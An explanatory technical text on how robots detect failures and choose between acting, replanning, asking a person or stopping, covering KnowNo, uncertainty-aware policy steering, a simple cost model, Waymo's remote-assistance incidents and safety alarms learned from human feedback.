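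Pooling can also produce high confidence in a repeated error. In the book example, an object behind the gripper might produce a reading of 0.8 although the robot is holding nothing. After one such reading, a threshold of 0.9 keeps both possibilities in the set, and the plan covers both. After a second image from the same position, the belief rises to 0.94, so the set can drop the true state, and the plan would no longer cover it. After five images, the belief is 0.999. The calculation assumes that each image is independent evidence, but the later ones add almost no information. Taking one reading per action helps because the robot has often moved in between, whereas at DoReMi's rate of five checks a second, the belief would reach 0.999 in about a second.

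Azran and Keren studied a related problem, in which something like bad lighting corrupts several predicates in the same image. The set still contained the true state in 84% to 98% of cases, while the single most likely state was correct in as few as 3.8%. However, they gave the program probabilities that accounted for how often the corruption occurred, and they didn't pool readings over time. The result is therefore weak evidence about a VLM that is confidently wrong in one image after another.

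A different sensor would help with both problems. Suppose a touch sensor in the gripper gives holding(book) a probability of 0.001 after a drop. In log-odds, that counts as much as five VLM readings of 0.2. This one reading would lower a belief capped at 0.95 to about 0.02, and the robot could replan at once.

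## Uncertainty-aware policy steering: choosing to act, ask a person or learn

A robot that has raised an alarm still has to choose a response. If it can ask a person, it needs a rule for when a question is worth the interruption. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) proposed such a rule in *Robots That Ask For Help*. Their system, KnowNo, is for robots that get their next step from a large language model.

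### Asking when several steps are plausible

In KnowNo, the LLM writes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The LLM gives each option a probability, and the options that reach a cutoff form the prediction set. If the set holds one option, the robot carries it out. If it holds more, the robot asks a person to choose.

Suppose a person tells the robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and the counter has a plastic bowl and a metal one. The cutoff is 0.3, and the LLM assigns 0.5 to the plastic bowl, 0.35 to the metal one and 0.15 to everything else. Both bowls are above the cutoff and therefore in the set, so the robot asks. If the person had mentioned plastic, the LLM might have assigned that bowl 0.9, and the robot would have acted without asking.

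The cutoff comes from conformal prediction, as in SAFE, but the held-out examples are 400 scenarios with the correct step marked. With the error rate set to 15%, the set contains the correct step in at least 85% of new scenarios of the same kind. For tasks with several steps, Ren and colleagues score each example by the step where the LLM gave the correct option the lowest probability, so the guarantee covers the whole sequence. The guarantee holds even if the LLM is poor, but a poor LLM produces larger sets and more questions. In one kitchen test, replacing PaLM 2 with GPT-3.5 raised the share of scenarios in which the robot asked a question from 67% to 86%.

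KnowNo's guarantee covers the choice of a step. It assumes that the scene description is correct, that the person answers correctly and that the robot can carry out the chosen step. With a real robot in an office kitchen, the choice was right in 87% of scenarios, but the robot completed the task in only 76%. The gap comes from scenarios where the robot chose correctly but failed to carry out its choice, and KnowNo has no check for this. For example, the robot may be sure that it should pick up the cup, because that is the only option in the set, but still fail to grasp it.

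When a robot arm could ask for help, it successfully sorted three food items according to a person's preferences in 74% of trials, compared with 38% without help. It asked at 58% of the steps and at least once in 92% of the trials, so somebody had to be available almost every time.

### Predicting what the skill will do

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, drop the assumption that the robot can carry out any step it chooses. In their method, uncertainty-aware policy steering (UPS), the options are the predicted results of movements that the learned policy has proposed. Before each phase of a task, such as grasping or placing, the program goes through five steps.

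1. The policy proposes ten sequences of movements.
2. A world model, a network that has learned to predict camera images, predicts where each sequence would lead. The policy plans only a short burst at a time, so the program gives it the last predicted image, collects the next burst and repeats this until the end of the phase.
3. A VLM describes each predicted outcome in a sentence, for example that the cup is in the left bin. The program merges identical descriptions and adds the option "none of the above".
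4. A second VLM, the verifier, gives each option a probability in light of the person's instruction.
5. The options that reach a conformal cutoff form the prediction set.

| Prediction set | Response |
|---|---|
| One outcome | Act: run the movements that should lead to it |
| Two or more options | Ask: put a question to the person, rewrite the instruction with the answer and repeat steps 4 and 5 |
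| Only "none of the above" | Learn: have a person take over the arm, and train on the correction |

The set can also be empty. If four options each have a probability of 0.25 and the cutoff is 0.3, none qualifies. The published rules don't cover this case, though stopping would be a sensible response.

VLMs tend to be overconfident in step 4, so the verifier first lists what the person might have meant and how likely each intention is. The probability of an option is then

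P(option | instruction) = Σ P(option | intention) × P(intention | instruction),

where the sum runs over the intentions. Suppose the person asks for a block to go into the hole on the side of their dominant hand, and all ten proposed movements put it in the right-hand hole. A VLM that answers directly tends to approve the right-hand hole and forget about left-handers. Now suppose the verifier considers the person right-handed with probability 0.6. For a right-hander it gives 0.95 to the right-hand hole and 0.05 to "none of the above", and for a left-hander the reverse. The right-hand hole then gets 0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59, and "none of the above" gets 0.41. With a cutoff of 0.3, both are in the set and the robot asks. If the person is left-handed, "none of the above" rises to 0.95 and becomes the only option left. The robot then requests an intervention, because no movement it has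 proposed would reach the left-hand hole.

The two systems also differ when several options are acceptable. KnowNo's set only has to include one of them, so if any soda will do, the robot may bring one without asking. Yuan and colleagues set their cutoff so that the set includes all of them, because they don't want the robot to guess an unstated preference. As a result, the robot asks even when the person doesn't care. For example, they class an instruction to move the cup into any bin as ambiguous, though asking which bin only wastes the person's time.

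When a person takes over, a small network learns the difference between their movements and those the policy would have made, and a classifier learns when to apply the correction. Afterwards, only five of the ten proposals include the correction, so the robot keeps its old abilities. The cutoff needs recalibrating because the policy has changed.

### Cups, blocks and nuts

A real arm had to put a cup into one of two bins, marked clean and dirty, or insert a table leg into one of two holes. A simulated arm had to put a square nut on a peg with its handle pointing left or right. Each task had 20 clear and 20 ambiguous instructions. The target for the prediction sets was 85%.

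Yuan and colleagues compared UPS with the policy on its own and with Forewarn, an earlier steering method in which the VLM picks one option without a calibrated cutoff. They also tested two methods that learn from interventions. In HG-DAgger, a person watches every run and decides when to step in. In EnsembleDAgger, the robot asks for help when several copies of the policy disagree.

| Successful runs out of 20 | Cup, clear | Cup, ambiguous | Nut, clear | Nut, ambiguous |
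|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 7 | 7 | 9 | 5 |
| Forewarn | 16 | 10 | 13 | 0 |
| UPS before learning | 17 | 13 | 12 | 11 |
| EnsembleDAgger after learning | 8 | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| HG-DAgger after learning | 10 | 11 | 12 | 9 |
| UPS after learning | 18 | 16 | 14 | 13 |

With clear instructions, Forewarn did nearly as well as UPS on the cup task, so most of the gain there came from considering ten proposals instead of running the first one. Questions should help when instructions are ambiguous. With ambiguous instructions, UPS had three more successes than Forewarn in 20 runs on the cup task, which could easily be chance, but on the nut task UPS succeeded 11 times and Forewarn never did. Forewarn requested help it didn't need in 12 of its 20 nut-task runs, so overconfidence wasn't the main reason it failed.

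The failures on the cup task changed in character after learning. Before it, UPS failed in 10 of 40 runs. In six of them the robot correctly recognised that it needed help, in one it asked for help unnecessarily, and in three it carried out a movement that the verifier had wrongly approved. After learning, all six remaining failures were of the last kind. Six in 40 is exactly the 15% that the calibration allows, but to the planner these are missed detections. (On the nut task, wrongly approved movements fell from six to four, so learning doesn't always have this effect.)

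UPS would also miss a cup that slips on the way to the bin, because the verifier runs only before the grasp and before the placement. Nothing checks the movement in between or the final result. The guarantee also depends on accurate predicted images and correct descriptions. Yuan and colleagues blame the world model for weaker results on the nut and the table leg, where success depends on precise contact. The real robot's test instructions came from the same list as the calibration instructions, so a household that phrases requests differently would be a harder test.

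UPS needed the least human help on all three tasks.

| Share of movement steps with human help | UPS | HG-DAgger | EnsembleDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| Table leg | 5% | 6% | 26% |
| Nut (simulation) | 6% | 20% | 27% |

This measure favours UPS by counting a question as a single movement step, although a person may need several seconds to read and answer it. It also favours HG-DAgger by ignoring the time a person spends watching under that method.

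### Putting a price on each response

Neither KnowNo nor UPS accounts for how bad a particular mistake would be. A robot using either one asks a person whenever two options remain, whether it might misplace a towel or put metal in a microwave. A simple loss model can include this difference. Let p be the probability that an alarm is right, meaning that the task will fail if the robot carries on. Suppose that a failure has a loss of 100 units. Replanning has a loss of 5 and prevents the failure 70% of the time. Asking a person has a loss of 20 and always prevents it. A safe stop has a loss of 30, because the task remains undone.

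| Response | Expected cost | p = 0.05 | p = 0.3 | p = 0.7 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 100p | 5 | 30 | 70 | 90 |
| Replan | 5 + 30p | 6.5 | 14 | 26 | 32 |
| Ask a person | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Stop safely | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Continuing has the lowest expected loss when 100p is less than 5 + 30p, which means p below about 0.07. Replanning is best from there to p = 0.5, where its expected loss reaches 20, and above that the robot should ask a person. If nobody is available, replanning remains best until its expected loss reaches 30, at p of about 0.83, and above that the robot should stop.

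The probability p that an alarm is real depends on how often the skill fails, not only on the monitor's detection rate. In the earlier example of 1,000 carries with 50 drops, fewer than a third of the alarms were real, so p is about 0.3 and the robot should replan. If a better skill drops the cup only 5 times, the same monitor raises 104 alarms, of which about 4 are real. Then p is about 0.04, and the robot should ignore the alarm. A conformal threshold fixes the false-alarm rate, but p still changes with the skill's failure rate.

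The thresholds are sensitive to how often replanning works. If replanning prevents only 30% of failures instead of 70%, its expected cost is 5 + 70p, and it is the best choice only between p = 0.17 and p = 0.21. At 25%, that range disappears, and the robot should continue when p is below 0.2 and ask when p is above 0.2.

### When a new plan repeats the mistake

Replanning is quick, doesn't need a person, and usually does little harm if the alarm was false. It works when the world has changed and the robot has detected the change, as when a cup has rolled to another part of the table. It is much less likely to work if the robot has perceived the scene incorrectly, because the planner starts from the same error, or if the action model is wrong, as with Shakey and the closed door. The 70% chance of success is therefore an average over very different cases. The chance is probably well below 70%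 if the new plan begins with the action that has just failed.

In the model, every failed replan has the full cost of 100. But if a second alarm detects that the new plan isn't working before any damage is done, the robot can still ask a person. The expected cost of replanning first and asking only if the new plan fails is 5 + 0.3p × 20 = 5 + 6p. This is less than 20 for every value of p, so if the second alarm is reliable, the robot should never ask first. However, the misreading that spoiled the new plan may also hide its failure from the second alarm.

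### When stopping is not safe

Stopping, or abstention, limits the damage without requiring the robot to know what went wrong. An arm that freezes above a table with a cup in its gripper does little harm, but a humanoid that freezes mid-step may fall, and a robot that stops in a doorway blocks the way out.

Robots that stop to ask for help can cause problems when many do so at once, as Waymo's robotaxis did in San Francisco. On 20 December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of the city and put out the traffic lights. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company's driverless cars treat a dark light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. The cars passed more than 7,000 dark lights that day and sent so many requests that a backlog formed. Cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion. Waymo suspended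 the service and had the cars pull over.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed, and called the event an "operational management failure". Engineers generally program such cars to stop and ask when unsure. The penalty of 30 for a safe stop is an estimate for one robot, and it can be far too low when hundreds stop for the same reason. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raises the possibility that hundreds of robotaxis could freeze in an earthquake, flood or fire. Stanford CIS, a centre for technology law, notes that some of the stopped cars were blocking each other. Somebody may have to free them in a particular order, which is difficult if remote workers handle each car's request separately.

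### When the person is late or wrong

A person can use knowledge the robot lacks and correct errors in the goal, the plan or the robot's interpretation of the scene. Asking a person is therefore the most versatile response, as long as they have time and answer correctly.

The cost of asking is 20 only if someone is free to answer. Waymo has about 70 remote assistance workers on duty at any time, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026). If each request took 30 seconds, they could answer 140 a minute. If a thousand requests arrived together, the last car would wait about seven minutes. Waymo's account of the power cut gives no waiting times. The company's main remedy was to give the cars information about the outage so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively and ask less often. In the cost model, a wait that raised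 the cost of asking from 20 to 35 would make asking worse than a safe stop.

The person a system asks for help can also be wrong. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US transport safety agency, describes a case in Austin, Texas, in January 2026. A Waymo car correctly stopped for a school bus that was picking up children, and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out. There was no collision, but it would have been better for the car to stay stopped.

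Senator Markey's office reports that all seven companies it questioned about remote assistance claimed their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. The office considers the Austin case a reason to doubt this. A robot that can overrule a person needs a way to judge the person's answer, but it asked because it couldn't judge the situation by itself. If the person in the cost model prevents only 90% of failures, asking costs 20 + 10p, and the robot should prefer replanning up to p = 0.75 instead of 0.5.

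The error rate may depend on how often the robot asks. Somebody who has confirmed a hundred obvious cases may well answer the next one without looking properly. Ren and colleagues and Yuan and colleagues counted requests for help, but neither group measured whether the answers got worse as the number of requests grew. People plausibly tire of false alarms, but these studies provide no estimate of that effect to use in the model.

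### Collecting people's judgments in advance

A person can also give most of their feedback before the robot is in use, when nobody is waiting for an answer. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025), a person watches recorded or simulated runs and stops each one at the moment it starts to look unsafe. Later, the robot raises an alarm when its state is too similar to one at which the person stopped a run.

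Suppose there are nine flagged states. For each, the program measures the distance to the nearest other flagged state. To miss at most 20% of unsafe runs, it uses the eighth-smallest of these nine distances as the alarm radius. The robot raises an alarm whenever it comes within that radius of any flagged state. A better version subtracts the distance to the nearest safe state, so the robot can pass close to a flagged state if it is even closer to a safe one.

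SAFE limits false alarms by calibrating its threshold on successful runs, whereas Feldman and colleagues limit misses by calibrating on unsafe ones. They guarantee that, on average over possible sets of flags, the robot misses at most a chosen share of the runs the person would have stopped. Repeated checks don't weaken this guarantee, because an extra check can only add a chance to catch the problem. But the method doesn't limit false alarms, and the lowest miss rate it can guarantee with n flags is 1/(n + 1), or about 4% with 25 flags.

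In one test, a simulated quadcopter crossed a room with four obstacles that its controller didn't know about, and crashed in 52% of flights. With an alarm built from 25 flagged crashes and a permitted miss rate of 20%, none of 50 test flights that stopped at an alarm ended in a collision. In another test, one of the researchers watched 200 simulated flights towards a gate and stopped the 45 that seemed likely to miss it. An alarm built from 30 of those stops and the drone's camera images kept its average miss rate below the chosen limit.

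Feldman and colleagues also tested a response between replanning and stopping. When its planned path enters the flagged region, the quadcopter switches to a backup mode and steers towards the nearest stretch of an earlier safe flight. With a permitted miss rate of 10%, this reduced collisions from 52% to 14% of flights. Forbidding the controller to enter the region, without the backup mode, reduced them only to 32%, because the controller took new routes and hit unflagged corners of the obstacles. For a robot arm, the equivalent would be returning to a pose from which it has often succeeded.

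The alarms reflect the person's caution. For a test with a real quadcopter, one researcher reviewed 100 simulated flights and flagged 52, some only because the drone passed too close above a table. In 30 real flights, the modified controller stayed higher above the table and no longer flew through a ladder.

The flags have to include each kind of failure. Feldman and colleagues collected flags only from flights that started in one half of the room. As they started more of the later flights in the other half, the miss rate rose far above the intended 5%. When a quarter of the original flights had started in the other half, the miss rate stayed close to 5% wherever the later flights began.
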